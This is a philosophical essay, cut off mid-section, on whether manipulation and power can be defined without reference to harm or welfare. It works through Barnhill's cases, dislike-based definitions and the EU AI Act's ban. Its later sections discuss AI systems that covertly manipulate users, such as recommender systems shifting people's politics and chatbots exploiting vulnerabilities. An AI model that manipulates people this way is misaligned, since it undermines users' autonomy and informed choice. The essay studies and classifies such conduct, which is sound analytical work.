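# Defining manipulation and empowerment without reference to harm or welfare

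## What the question is and how a definition is tested

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do, believe or feel something, and most writers distinguish it from both honest argument and force. Empowerment is an increase in a person's power. A friend can manipulate you into something that is good for you, and you can gain a power that never does you any good, even though in ordinary speech manipulation suggests harm and empowerment suggests benefit. Some philosophers and political theorists have therefore tried to define manipulation and power without mentioning harm or welfare, though others doubt that anyone can.

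Two cases illustrate the difficulty. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a stubborn patient who refuses his heart medicine, although it would greatly lower his risk of a second heart attack. A nurse says to him, flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. In the other case, a woman puts a large sum in the bank at thirty and dies at eighty without touching it. Nobody else knew about the money, it gave her no particular comfort, and she lived just as she would have without it.

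The patient is better off for what the nurse did, and the woman is no better off for her savings. Anyone who thinks those facts settle whether the nurse manipulated the patient, or whether the savings gave the woman power, has already put welfare into the definitions.

### Where manipulation and power sit

Todd's *Manipulation* (2013) starts with two attempts to get money from a woman called Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over. Rick, who works for a charity, gives her what he takes to be the moral reasons for helping people in need. Cody is coercing her and Rick is using rational persuasion, but neither is manipulating her. Manipulation covers some of the ways of influencing people that use neither threats nor reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics such as charming people into wanting to please you, nagging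 them, making them feel guilty about what they prefer, and making them doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on yours.

Not everything in the region qualifies. A man who wears cologne on a date offers no reasons and makes no threats, yet Todd expects many people to balk at calling this attempted manipulation. So "neither persuasion nor coercion" only says where to look. (Writers on free will also use the word for neuroscientists who implant desires by remote control, which is a more drastic thing than anything the nurse did.)

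Power has two standard senses. Power-to is the capacity to bring things about. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin supports this sense with etymology, since the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere* both mean "to be able". Power-over is the capacity to affect what another person does. In Robert Dahl's version, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Theorists disagree about whether power-over is a kind of power-to or a separate concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005).

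The savings example concerns power-to, because the woman could have bought a house. The nurse's success is a minor case of power-over, because the patient did what he would not otherwise have done. The two topics overlap here, since anyone who manipulates someone exercises power over them by some special means, which a definition of manipulation has to specify.

### What manipulation is, and why it is wrong when it is

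The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation separates two questions. The definition question, which the entry calls the identification question, is which influences are manipulation. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, recommends answering the definition question first. He notes that you might manipulate your spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health, and that a doctor might do the same to a patient. On his approach, people can agree that these are cases of manipulation and still argue about whether they are wrong.

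The order matters because the definition of manipulation limits what anyone can then say about its wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme example. If manipulation is every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then the man with the cologne has done wrong. Almost everyone will reject that conclusion, so they must also reject either the definition or the moral claim.

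The same restriction applies to harm. If a definition requires that the target, the person whom the influence is meant to affect, ends up worse off, then the nurse did not manipulate the patient, and the question "may you manipulate people for their own good?" has no cases to apply to. A definition that leaves harm out allows for manipulation that benefits its target. If any of that manipulation is wrong, harm to the target cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong.

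Many people think that some influence is wrong even when it benefits its target. Consider nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to steer people toward better decisions. According to the encyclopedia, pointing out that nudges benefit their targets does not settle the dispute over whether they are wrongfully manipulative, and few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target. This is decent evidence that harm is not the only thing that makes manipulation wrong. It is weaker evidence against defining manipulation by harm, because someone who defends that definition can reply that a beneficial nudge is wrong for some other reason and is not manipulation.

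### Welfare and harm

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. It differs from how morally good the person is, since a gift to charity may be admirable whether or not giving was good for the giver. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the standard objections to each.

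According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without your knowing you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, and if he was right, something besides experience matters to welfare.

Desire theories avoid the problem of the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a novel never writes one on the machine. But these theories have to specify which desires count. If only present desires do, an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his own head to spite his mother is best off pulling the trigger. If the total over a lifetime counts, Derek Parfit's imaginary drug looks like a benefit, because every morning it creates a strong desire for itself that the addict can satisfy for free, even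 though it gives no pleasure. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life solves the problem of the drug, but not that of a monk who entered the monastery as a small child and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside. A further version counts informed desires, those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. But John Rawls's brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass at Harvard. Some philosophers accept that grass-counting is then the best life for her.

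According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people in ways that do not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Autonomy, the informed and reflective running of one's own life, may be one of them. If it is, an influence that interferes with your autonomy takes away some of your welfare, even when it benefits you far more in other ways. Manipulation might then always involve some loss of welfare, even if its definition does not mention welfare.

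Harm is usually a matter of comparison. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person overall exactly when their life would have gone better in the possible world most similar to the actual one where the event does not happen. If the patient would otherwise have left the pill in its cup, the nurse's flirting did him good. If the nurse would otherwise have persuaded him with plain reasons, the flirting probably did him neither good nor harm. This is a problem for defining manipulation by harm, because the flirting is the same in both cases.

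The account has critics. Ben Bradley imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. The account seems to imply that Batman harmed Robin, when he only failed to benefit him. Hanna accepts this result, provided that Batman really would have handed the clubs over, but considers the harm very small. Hanna suspects that people resist the word "harm" here because they tend to call an act harmful when they think it wrong. Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) makes a broader objection: in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without it nor true that the victim would not have been. If so, a definition of manipulation that relied on comparative harm would often leave it unsettled whether an act is manipulative. Defenders of the account usually count its neutrality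 about what "better off" means as an advantage, but De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is an illusion. The account is still the dominant one, and below, "harm" means harm as this account defines it unless a rival is named.

### Four kinds of analysis

A welfare-based analysis defines manipulation or power in terms of the person's welfare, interests or harm. A dislike-based analysis defines either one in terms of what the person objects to, or would object to under stated conditions, such as knowing what the influencer was up to. A process-based analysis defines manipulation by how the influence works or how the influencer chooses it, whatever its results. A capacity-based analysis defines power by what a person could bring about, whether or not they do.

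Welfare-based and dislike-based analyses differ even if desire theorists are right that welfare consists in getting what you want. They can look the same on that view, because an influence that makes you worse off leaves your desires less fulfilled on the whole, which is close to saying that you would mind it. But a desire theorist counts everything the patient wants. He presumably wants to live, so the medicine leaves him better off overall. A dislike-based analysis considers only his attitude to how the nurse got him to take it, and he may resent that while being glad to be alive.

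They also differ over desires the patient does not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, even on the informed-desire view, people must actually have a desire before its fulfilment can benefit them. A dislike-based analysis can rely on a hypothetical objection. The patient never thought about the flirting, but he would have objected had he recognized it as a technique. The gap between what people dislike and what is bad for them is even wider for hedonists and objective list theorists, since many people dislike things that are good for them.

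As Rabenberg explains in *Harm*, Seana Shiffrin drops the comparison with other possible worlds and treats a harm as a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes substantially with their will. A harm-based definition of manipulation that uses this view of harm is close to a dislike-based one.

### The method of cases

*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) describes the procedure that most philosophers of manipulation follow. Someone proposes conditions as necessary (every case of manipulation meets them) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all is manipulation). Others then look for cases, real or invented, where our judgment differs from what the conditions imply.

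A counterexample can show that a definition is too broad or too narrow, and Barnhill gives both kinds. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define psychological manipulation as influence that works by changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding. Barnhill argues that this is too broad because it includes anyone who asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious way. Defining manipulation as covert influence is too narrow, because a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil is manipulating her even if she sees exactly what he is doing. Barnhill also uses matched pairs. In her view, baking cookies before an open house so that the smell will sell the house is manipulation, but putting fresh cookies in a bakery's open window is not. Both use the smell to attract buyers, so a good definition has to identify some other difference between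 them.

Matched pairs are also the right tool for the question about welfare, with the influence kept fixed and the outcome changed. In a second version of the nurse case, the nurse says the same line to the same patient, but the pharmacy has mixed up the bottles and the pill injures him. If "manipulated" fits both versions or neither, the outcome makes no difference to whether he was manipulated. Barnhill counts the original case as manipulation and uses it against a definition that requires targets to act against their own best interests. The savings case allows a similar test. If the woman spends everything on her last day, the question is whether she became powerful that morning or had been powerful for fifty years.

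Jongepier and Klenk list several doubts about how much such verdicts can prove. The method assumes that concepts can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions, and many may not be. It relies on "our" intuitions, which may be those of philosophers from a few rich Western countries. Surveys would widen the sample, but laypeople's answers are a poor guide if manipulation turns out to be a technical notion. Sunstein asks whether the disagreement is about intuitions, ordinary usage, the majority's opinion or something else.

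The concept of manipulation may also be vague. Felicia Ackerman suggests that many features bear on whether something is manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, subtlety and ulterior motives, but that no single one is necessary and no sharp rule determines which combinations suffice. Todd finds it plausible that cases of manipulation share only a family resemblance. Barnhill is tempted by Ackerman's view, and jokes that she will retreat to it once the counterexamples to her own definition pile up. Jongepier and Klenk note that if cases of manipulation have no common element, there cannot be a single moral reason against all of them. Testing definitions against cases is still useful if the concept is vague, because a definition that gets a central case wrong has a serious problem.

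According to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about AI design, people are more likely to speak of "counsel" when an interaction seems good to them and of "manipulation" when it seems bad. Hanna suspected much the same about "harm". If people's verdicts depend on whether they approve, and their approval depends on outcomes, then harm will look like part of the concept of manipulation even if it only affects how readily we use the word. Readers who are pleased that the patient took his medicine may hesitate to say that the nurse manipulated him, and their reluctance would then be poor evidence about what manipulation is.

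### Leaving out welfare and leaving out values

A definition can leave out welfare and still depend on value judgments. In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, for instance by making a person feel guilt out of proportion to the offence. This definition doesn't mention welfare, but applying it to that example requires a value judgment about how much guilt is appropriate. Barnhill's amended version adds that the person must fall short in ways typically or probably not in her self-interest, which reintroduces welfare. A moralized definition, which makes manipulation wrong by definition as murder is, could also leave out welfare, but it would be as value-laden as a definition can be.

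*Power and Luck* (2012) aims for a purely analytical concept of power, independent of normative judgments, so that theorists who will never agree on whether the powerful act legitimately could at least agree on who has power. This is more ambitious than only leaving out welfare, which Thomas Hobbes nearly or fully achieved when he defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future apparent good. An "apparent good" is whatever seems good to the person who wants it, so a man with the means to drink himself to death has power in Hobbes's sense.

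## Manipulation defined by harm or by the target's interests

People who manipulate others usually want something from them and usually harm them in getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions manipulation that leads to subordination and even abuse in relationships, contracts that exploit the people who sign them, and political manipulation that weakens democratic institutions. On the simplest welfare-based analysis, manipulating people means influencing them, without force or threats, in a way that leaves them worse off. That would explain why "manipulative" sounds like an accusation. But the nurse's patient ends up better off, so anyone who wants to keep welfare in the definition and still say that the nurse manipulated him needs a subtler definition, which Barnhill tries to provide.

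### Why Barnhill adds a welfare clause

Barnhill starts from Noggle's idea that manipulators make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals, but she thinks it covers too much. She supports this with two fictional cases about President George W. Bush, inspired by a passage in *The Dark Side*, Jane Mayer's book on the Bush administration's war on terror. According to Mayer, Secretary of State Colin Powell thought that Bush was easy to manipulate because he wanted people to see him making hard choices, and that Vice President Dick Cheney knew how to exploit this.

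In both cases Bush is unsure whether to approve torturing prisoners at Guantanamo, tapping phones without court approval and invading Iraq. In one case Cheney plays on Bush's "cowboy self-image" by telling him that he is the kind of man who makes the tough decisions that others, too worried about their popularity, lack the courage to make. Bush is insecure and needs to think of himself as a tough guy, so he approves all three policies. In the other case the political adviser Karl Rove tells Bush that decisions which look tough will make him more popular and ensure his re-election. Rove believes this. Bush wants to win, so he approves the same policies. Barnhill concludes that Cheney manipulated Bush, whereas Rove only gave him information and advice.

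If manipulation is just making someone fall short of ideals, it is hard to see why Rove isn't manipulating Bush. Invading a country to keep your job is far too self-interested, and a president who does it feels too little guilt and compassion. Barnhill stipulates that Rove knows this. She then compares Bush with Janice, whose father thinks she should save her money but talks her out of a trip to Brazil by saying that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels too much guilt and gives her own wishes too little weight, while Bush does the reverse. Both fall short of ideals, yet only Janice's father seems to be manipulating anyone. The obvious difference is that he pushes Janice away from her own interests, while Rove pushes Bush toward his.

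This is a good argument for a welfare clause, and probably the best available, because it doesn't depend on the unpleasant associations of the word "manipulation". Its weak point is that Bush's failing in the re-election case is moral. His belief about the voters may be true, it bears on something he wants, and he reasons from it correctly. If the only ideals that mattered were good reasoning and feelings that fit the facts, Rove wouldn't count as manipulating Bush, and the account wouldn't need to mention Bush's interests. So the two cases show that Noggle's account needs a restriction, but restricting which ideals count might work as well as adding a welfare clause.

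### How the clause came to include "typically"

Barnhill first considers adding the condition that the target doesn't act in her best interests, but the nurse case rules this out. She then tries an exception under which making people more self-interested is never manipulation, even when they are already too self-interested. She calls this turning up the self-interest dial. The exception separates Rove, who turns up the dial, from the nurse, who acts in the patient's interest but doesn't make him more self-interested.

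Barnhill gives up the exception because of a further case. Rove worries that Bush isn't motivated enough to win. Bush went to Yale and feels intense competitive malice toward graduates of Princeton, so Rove reminds him that his likely opponent is one. Barnhill is of two minds about whether this is manipulation. If the malice is cold, a settled part of Bush's personality that he controls, Rove doesn't seem to be manipulating him. If it is a hot emotion that Bush cannot fully control, Rove does seem to be. She thinks this is because acting on controlled malice is likely to serve Bush's interests, while uncontrolled malice tends to make people act wildly, which typically does not serve their interests. She therefore writes "typically", because she is asking how a way of falling short of ideals generally works out for a person, which may differ from how it works out this time.

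In the last Bush case, Rove secretly works for Bush's opponent. He makes the same remark about Princeton, knowing that Bush's malice will show during a debate and that voters will desert him over it. Barnhill thinks that Rove is manipulating Bush even if the malice is the cold and usually helpful kind, and she adds a second alternative to her definition to cover the case. In her 2012 draft, you manipulate a person when you intentionally and directly influence her beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of your own ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in a way that is either typically not in her self-interest or likely not to be in the present context. The version she published in 2014 leaves out "intentionally" and no longer specifies whose ideals count.

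An influence that makes someone fall short of ideals therefore escapes the definition only if it is good for her on both counts:

| | Likely good for the target in this context | Likely bad for the target in this context |
|---|---|---|
| **Typically good for the target** | Rove's advice about re-election: not manipulation | The turncoat's remark about Princeton: manipulation |
| **Typically bad for the target** | The nurse's flirting: manipulation | Baking cookies to sell a house: manipulation |

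### The nurse, and what "typically" leaves for welfare to do

Cheney and Rove get Bush to approve the same policies, so if Rove is right about the voters, Cheney's flattery also wins Bush the election. Bush may then fare equally well in both cases, although only Cheney manipulated him, so the difference can't lie in what happens to Bush. The word "typically" allows for this, since deciding out of insecurity is a bad habit even when it happens to win an election.

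The same reasoning applies to the nurse. It is a bad habit to decide whether to take heart medicine by whether it pleases someone who is flirting with you, so on Barnhill's definition the nurse manipulated her patient, even though she did him good. She also manipulated him in the version where the pharmacy has mixed up the bottles and the pill injures him. She doesn't know about the mix-up, and her flirting and his susceptibility to it are the same in both versions.

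A real experiment comes close to a matched pair of this kind. Sunstein describes how Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer posts with negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer negative posts themselves, and the same held for positive ones. Sunstein attributes the widespread alarm that followed to people realizing that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings, whether to make them sadder or happier. If manipulation requires actual harm, Facebook manipulated at most the users it made sadder. It may not have made anyone happier, since the words people post are weak evidence of how they feel. But if it did, it used the same method on those users as on the ones it made sadder, and it would be odd to say that it manipulated only the sadder ones.

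Welfare is still part of Barnhill's definition despite the word "typically". She uses it to sort kinds of influence, much as the definition of "poison" uses harm to sort substances. A poison is a substance that tends to injure those who swallow it, and it is still a poison when a small dose does nothing or even cures someone. In a single case, however, how the target fares makes no difference. Whether the nurse manipulated the patient depends on what sort of weakness she was playing on.

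Whether a response is "typically" good for someone depends on how the response is classified, and a single act can be classified in many ways. The patient is doing what a flirtatious person wants, which is usually a bad policy. He is also doing what a flirtatious nurse wants with his own prescription, which is usually an excellent one. Under the second description, his response is good for him both typically and in the present context, so the nurse no longer counts as a manipulator.

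Barnhill's informal version of her definition gives her a partial answer. It says that to manipulate people is to make them succumb to a weakness, meaning a trait that tends to make people fall short of ideals in ways that typically don't serve them. The patient's weakness for flirting is the same trait in the hospital as in a bar, so it can count as a weakness even when giving in to it helps him. But if only nurses ever flirted with a patient, and only to get him to take his pills, his weakness would do him nothing but good. On this version, his nurses would never manipulate him, although the same words would manipulate a patient whose weakness for flirting typically didn't serve him.

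A defender could reply that "typically" refers to people in general. Whether this nurse is a manipulator would then depend on why other people flirt. If everyone who flattered or nagged did so only for their targets' good, flattery and nagging would no longer be manipulation, even though the techniques were the same. It seems more natural to call them beneficial manipulation.

### The abusive partner

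In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. According to the entry, it is plausible that Irving's action is not wrong on balance but still counts against him morally, because it would have been better to find a non-manipulative way to help her. The entry uses the case to question whether manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy.

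This case is a bigger problem for a welfare-based definition than the nurse case. The nurse got around the patient's refusal, so an objective list theorist who counts autonomy as part of welfare can say that the patient lost something, even if he gained more. It is less clear that Tonya lost any autonomy. Irving helped her carry out a decision she had made for herself, and he protected her from someone who would have hurt her. If he manipulated her, manipulation can serve both the target's interests and her own considered choice.

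The word "typically" in Barnhill's definition doesn't obviously help here. The encyclopedia doesn't specify Irving's tactic, so suppose he works on Tonya's fear of her partner until it is far greater than even this partner warrants. Irving knows the fear is excessive, so Tonya falls short of his ideals for emotion. But too much fear of an abuser is probably not typically against a woman's interests, because too little could harm her much more. Tonya's fear is also likely to be good for her in the present context. Irving therefore belongs in the same cell of the table as Rove with his advice about re-election, and Barnhill's definition implies that Irving did not manipulate Tonya.

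One can avoid this result by choosing a broader description. Being open to fears that other people stir up is typically bad for a person, and on that description Irving is again a manipulator. This description may well be the right one, but the main reason to prefer it is that we already think Irving manipulated her, so the description can't also be evidence that he did.

Irving probably did more than protect his friend, though someone could accept the result and say that this was all he did. Tonya could find out years later, be grateful to him, and still complain that he had manipulated her, without contradicting herself.

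### Harm without manipulation

A doctor explains the options to a patient and recommends an operation with a good record. The patient agrees for the reasons the doctor gave, and dies during the operation. On the counterfactual comparative account, the advice harmed him, because without it he would have lived longer. But nobody manipulated him, so harm isn't enough for manipulation, even when influence causes the harm. Barnhill's definition correctly excludes this case because the patient reasoned well from good information, and so didn't fall short of an ideal. The welfare clause plays no part in excluding it.

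A person can mean to hurt someone without manipulating them. Suppose a man tells a woman that her husband is having an affair because he wants to see her suffer. If what he tells her is true, matters to her and isn't exaggerated, he is being cruel but not manipulative. People can also manipulate others with true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes, all of them real. Whether the person who stays home loses a holiday or nothing at all affects how much harm the speaker did, but not whether the speaker manipulated them.

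Honest advice causes more trouble for the part of Barnhill's definition about the present context. Suppose the loyal Rove gives his usual advice about re-election, unaware that the voters are sick of war and that the advice is likely to ruin Bush. He has still made Bush fall short of ideals in a way that is likely to be bad for Bush in the present context, so he is a manipulator under the definition, though it seems more accurate to call him a bad adviser.

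Barnhill could repair this by saying that "likely" means likely as far as the influencer can tell. Her draft already treats ideals this way, since the ideals that count there are the manipulator's. The turncoat would then count as manipulating Bush, because he expects to hurt him, and the loyal Rove would not. The repair fits less well with the published wording, which doesn't mention intention or the manipulator's ideals. It also makes Bush's interests matter to this part of the definition only through what Rove believes about them, which brings it close to a process-based analysis, one about how the influencer chooses the influence.

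### What a welfarist can say against manipulation

A welfarist judges acts and rules by their effects on people's welfare. Sunstein's book contains material for a welfarist argument against manipulation without defining manipulation as harmful.

Sunstein writes that many people object to paternalistic coercion, such as forcing people to wear seatbelts or eat healthier food, because they think choosers know best what is good for them, meaning what fits their preferences, desires and values. Even choosers who don't know best, the objection continues, can learn from their mistakes. He adds that these points also bear on what manipulation is and why it is wrong. Applied to manipulation, the argument would be that the target usually knows more than the manipulator about her own life and what she wants from it, and that the manipulator often has something to gain. An influence that bypasses her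 judgment therefore tends to replace a better-informed decision with a worse-informed and less impartial one, and she learns less from the result because the decision was hardly hers. So manipulation will usually make people worse off, even though some manipulators mean well and some of those are right.

This argument only works if the definition leaves the effects of manipulation open. If manipulation were harmful by definition, we would learn almost nothing from being told that it tends to make people worse off. A welfarist who objects to manipulation because of its effects therefore has a reason to keep harm out of the definition. Barnhill and the welfarist both think that being open to this sort of influence is usually bad for people, so they may agree on the facts. But Barnhill treats this as part of what makes the influence manipulation, while the welfarist learns it by looking at the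 results of manipulation.

The argument gives welfarists only a presumption against manipulation, because it fails when the chooser does not know best, as with the stubborn patient. Sunstein defines manipulation before evaluating it, but he does not completely separate the two. His preferred definitions, which he doesn't offer as exhaustive, will "embed something like an account" of why manipulation is presumptively wrong, though such an account need not mention harm.

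### Harm as a separate condition

Researchers and legislators who worry about manipulation by AI systems mostly want to prevent harm, but several distinguish manipulation from harm. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues described four axes along which notions of manipulation vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The incentives axis is whether a system gets more reward in training if it changes people's behavior, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

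Treating harm as a separate axis makes it possible to describe an influence as highly covert but harmless. Carroll and colleagues warn that the negative connotations of "manipulation" may lead people to assume it has to be harmful, and they suggest paternalistic nudges as possible cases of beneficial manipulation. Their example, the choice of default on organ donor forms, is not a very good one for the present question, because the nudge targets donors but mostly benefits patients waiting for organs.

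They also have a practical reason for caution about harm. Suppose a user's politics have shifted since she joined a platform that uses a recommender system, the software that chooses what users see. To know whether the system harmed her, you have to know how her views would have changed without it. But "without it" could mean a random selection of posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's system or no platform at all. She might have become more polarized anyway. Even after choosing a comparison, you have to decide whether her new views are worse than her old ones, which is a politically fraught judgment. People who disagree about that can still agree that the system changed her views covertly, if their definition of manipulation doesn't require them to settle the question of harm first.

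A definition that leaves out harm can also be too broad. According to Carroll and colleagues, some researchers have proposed classifying all intentional influence as manipulative, whether harmful or not. This would include a system that orders math exercises so that students learn more, even if a student asked for it. The proposal fails because it removes harm without adding another criterion to distinguish manipulation from other intentional influence.

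*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses the other three axes to define "purposefully manipulative techniques", a phrase in the European Union's draft law on AI. It proposes that a technique is manipulative if the system has an incentive to influence people and does so intentionally and covertly, whether or not this causes harm. However, its proposed definition of deception requires that the system's behavior be likely to cause someone significant harm. This difference seems unjustified, since people can be deceived without being harmed.

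The law itself, the AI Act, contains a harm condition, and its position in the text matters. The ban on manipulation is in Article 5(1)(a). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026, adding bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It did not change the wording on manipulation, as one can see from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

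1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim at distorting people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm to the person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

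Manipulation appears in condition 2, and harm does not appear until condition 4. The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative techniques". The Commission interprets them as techniques that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence, alter or control people's behavior in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. It adds that neither the system nor the company behind it has to intend harm.

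In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer its users toward a healthier life and get them to quit smoking. The ban does not apply, because the long-term health benefits outweigh any discomfort and stress the users may suffer. In another, a well-being chatbot exploits its users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies here because some users can be expected to follow the advice and have heart attacks, even if the provider never intended that. The guidelines list the smoking chatbot among manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are not likely to cause significant harm, a category that would make little sense if manipulation were harmful by definition. The same list includes training exercises that imitate phishing emails, which may exploit people's cognitive biases without their knowledge,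 but only temporarily and in order to teach them.

The guidelines treat consent differently from benefit. According to the Commission, a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language is not manipulative if it operates transparently and its users have freely agreed to it. The Commission does not say the same of the smoking chatbot, which falls outside the ban because it does no significant harm.

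Article 5(1)(a) therefore mostly does not cover beneficial manipulation, or manipulation that does only minor harm, such as bruises or temporary discomfort. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, which gives the Commission a reason to read the ban narrowly that is unrelated to the concept of manipulation. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

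The ban can also apply when manipulation benefits its target, because the harm can fall on someone else. If a chatbot manipulates a salesman into a fraud that makes him rich and costs his customers their savings, the system meets the harm condition even though he may be better off. Manipulation that does too little harm for Article 5 may still be illegal under other EU law, such as consumer protection law, which has no threshold of significant harm.

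## Manipulation defined by what the target dislikes or would reject

A dislike-based definition leaves the standard to the targets, so unlike a welfare-based definition, it doesn't need a view about what is good for people. The political theorist Robert Goodin came close to this idea in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*. In his test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, he asks whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it.

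Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, takes "putative will" to mean the decision that the target would have made without the manipulation, not what the target wants deep down. The nurse's patient was going to refuse his medicine, so her flirting went against his putative will, even though he wanted to live and enjoyed the flirting.

On this reading, the question about will does little to distinguish manipulation from other influence, because honest argument also gets people to do what they would not otherwise have done, as does every exercise of power in Dahl's sense. Deception therefore has to distinguish them, and Noggle doubts that it can. The "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential campaign showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. People often cite it as a model case of political manipulation, but its appeal to fear doesn't seem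 deceptive. Neither do nagging and peer pressure.

The word "will" also causes a problem. Suppose Tonya would have gone back to her abusive partner if Irving had left her alone. Then Irving went against her putative will, but he also helped her do what she had decided to do. A dislike-based analysis avoids this problem because it depends on Tonya's attitude to what Irving did, not on the decision she would have made.

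### Why let the target set the standard

A dislike-based analysis treats manipulation a little like trespass. Walking across a field without the owner's permission is trespass whether or not the walker tramples the crops. Similarly, if a patient resents the way a nurse got him to take his medicine, we can decide whether he has a complaint without showing that it harmed him or choosing between hedonism and other theories of welfare.

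A practical advantage of this definition is that one can ask a user whether she minds how a recommender system changed her politics without judging whether her new views are worse. The definition also allows for differences between people. Some patients would find the nurse's flirting insulting and others would find it funny, and it isn't obvious that a definition should overrule either group. It also explains how Tonya can be grateful to Irving while complaining about his methods.

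The hard part is to say when the target has to object and how much she has to know.

### Objecting at the time

On the simplest version, an influence is manipulation if the target dislikes it while it is happening. This leaves out every influence the target doesn't notice, and many that she notices and enjoys. For example, Bush liked hearing from Cheney that he was the kind of man who makes tough decisions.

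This definition also includes too much. The encyclopedia describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. The arguer is a nuisance and perhaps disrespectful, but he isn't manipulating her. The encyclopedia uses the example to object to Marcia Baron's suggestion that manipulativeness is a vice of excess in influencing others, but it works equally well against this definition.

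A defender could reply that the listener objects to the conversation, when the definition should count only objections to the way the arguments change her mind. That would rule out most cases where the speaker is merely a nuisance. But suppose a woman asks her sister not to show her the bank statements that prove her husband has gambled away their savings. Her sister shows her anyway, and she believes them. She didn't want to lose her trust in her husband, least of all by seeing proof, so she objects to the way her sister changed her mind, even though her sister didn't manipulate her. The case is also awkward for most of the other versions, since the woman already knows how the influence works, would have refused it beforehand, and may go on wishing she had never seen the statements.

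### Objecting after learning how it worked

Hidden influences are less of a problem if we ask what the target would think if he knew about them. The patient would have objected if he had recognized the flirting as a technique, so the nurse manipulated him. This is still true if the pharmacy has mixed up the bottles, provided he learns only about the flirting. If he also learns what the pill will do to him, he may forgive the nurse in one version and be furious with her in the other. The definition should therefore ask how he would react if he learned only how the influence works.

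Even with that limit, his reaction may depend on how someone describes what she did. "She flirted with you to get her way" and "she cheered you up so that you would take your medicine" are both true, but he might resent what she did only when he hears the first description.

People's reactions also vary for reasons that seem irrelevant to whether they were manipulated. A student who prides herself on needing no help learns that her teacher chose vivid examples because students remember them better. She is annoyed, but her teacher didn't manipulate her. A retired car salesman buys a car and realizes on the way home that the young man who sold it to him used every trick in the trade. He is delighted by how well the young man manipulated him, but because he doesn't object, this version implies that there was no manipulation.

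### Objecting in hindsight

Hindsight makes the problem of outcomes worse. A year later, the patient whose medicine worked may laugh about the nurse, while the patient who got the wrong pill will probably never forgive her. If their opinions at that point determine whether she manipulated them, then a definition that was supposed to leave out harm still depends on it, through the target's feelings.

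A hindsight test also fails to count the most successful manipulation as manipulation. Steven Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy, in hindsight, about the brainwashing. Telling her how it worked may not help, because she may still be glad it was done. The more completely an influence takes over a person's judgment, the less likely she is to object to it afterwards. This seems to me a decisive objection to defining manipulation by hindsight alone. It also weakens the version about learning how the influence worked, if the target learns this only after the influence has changed her judgment.

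### Objecting beforehand

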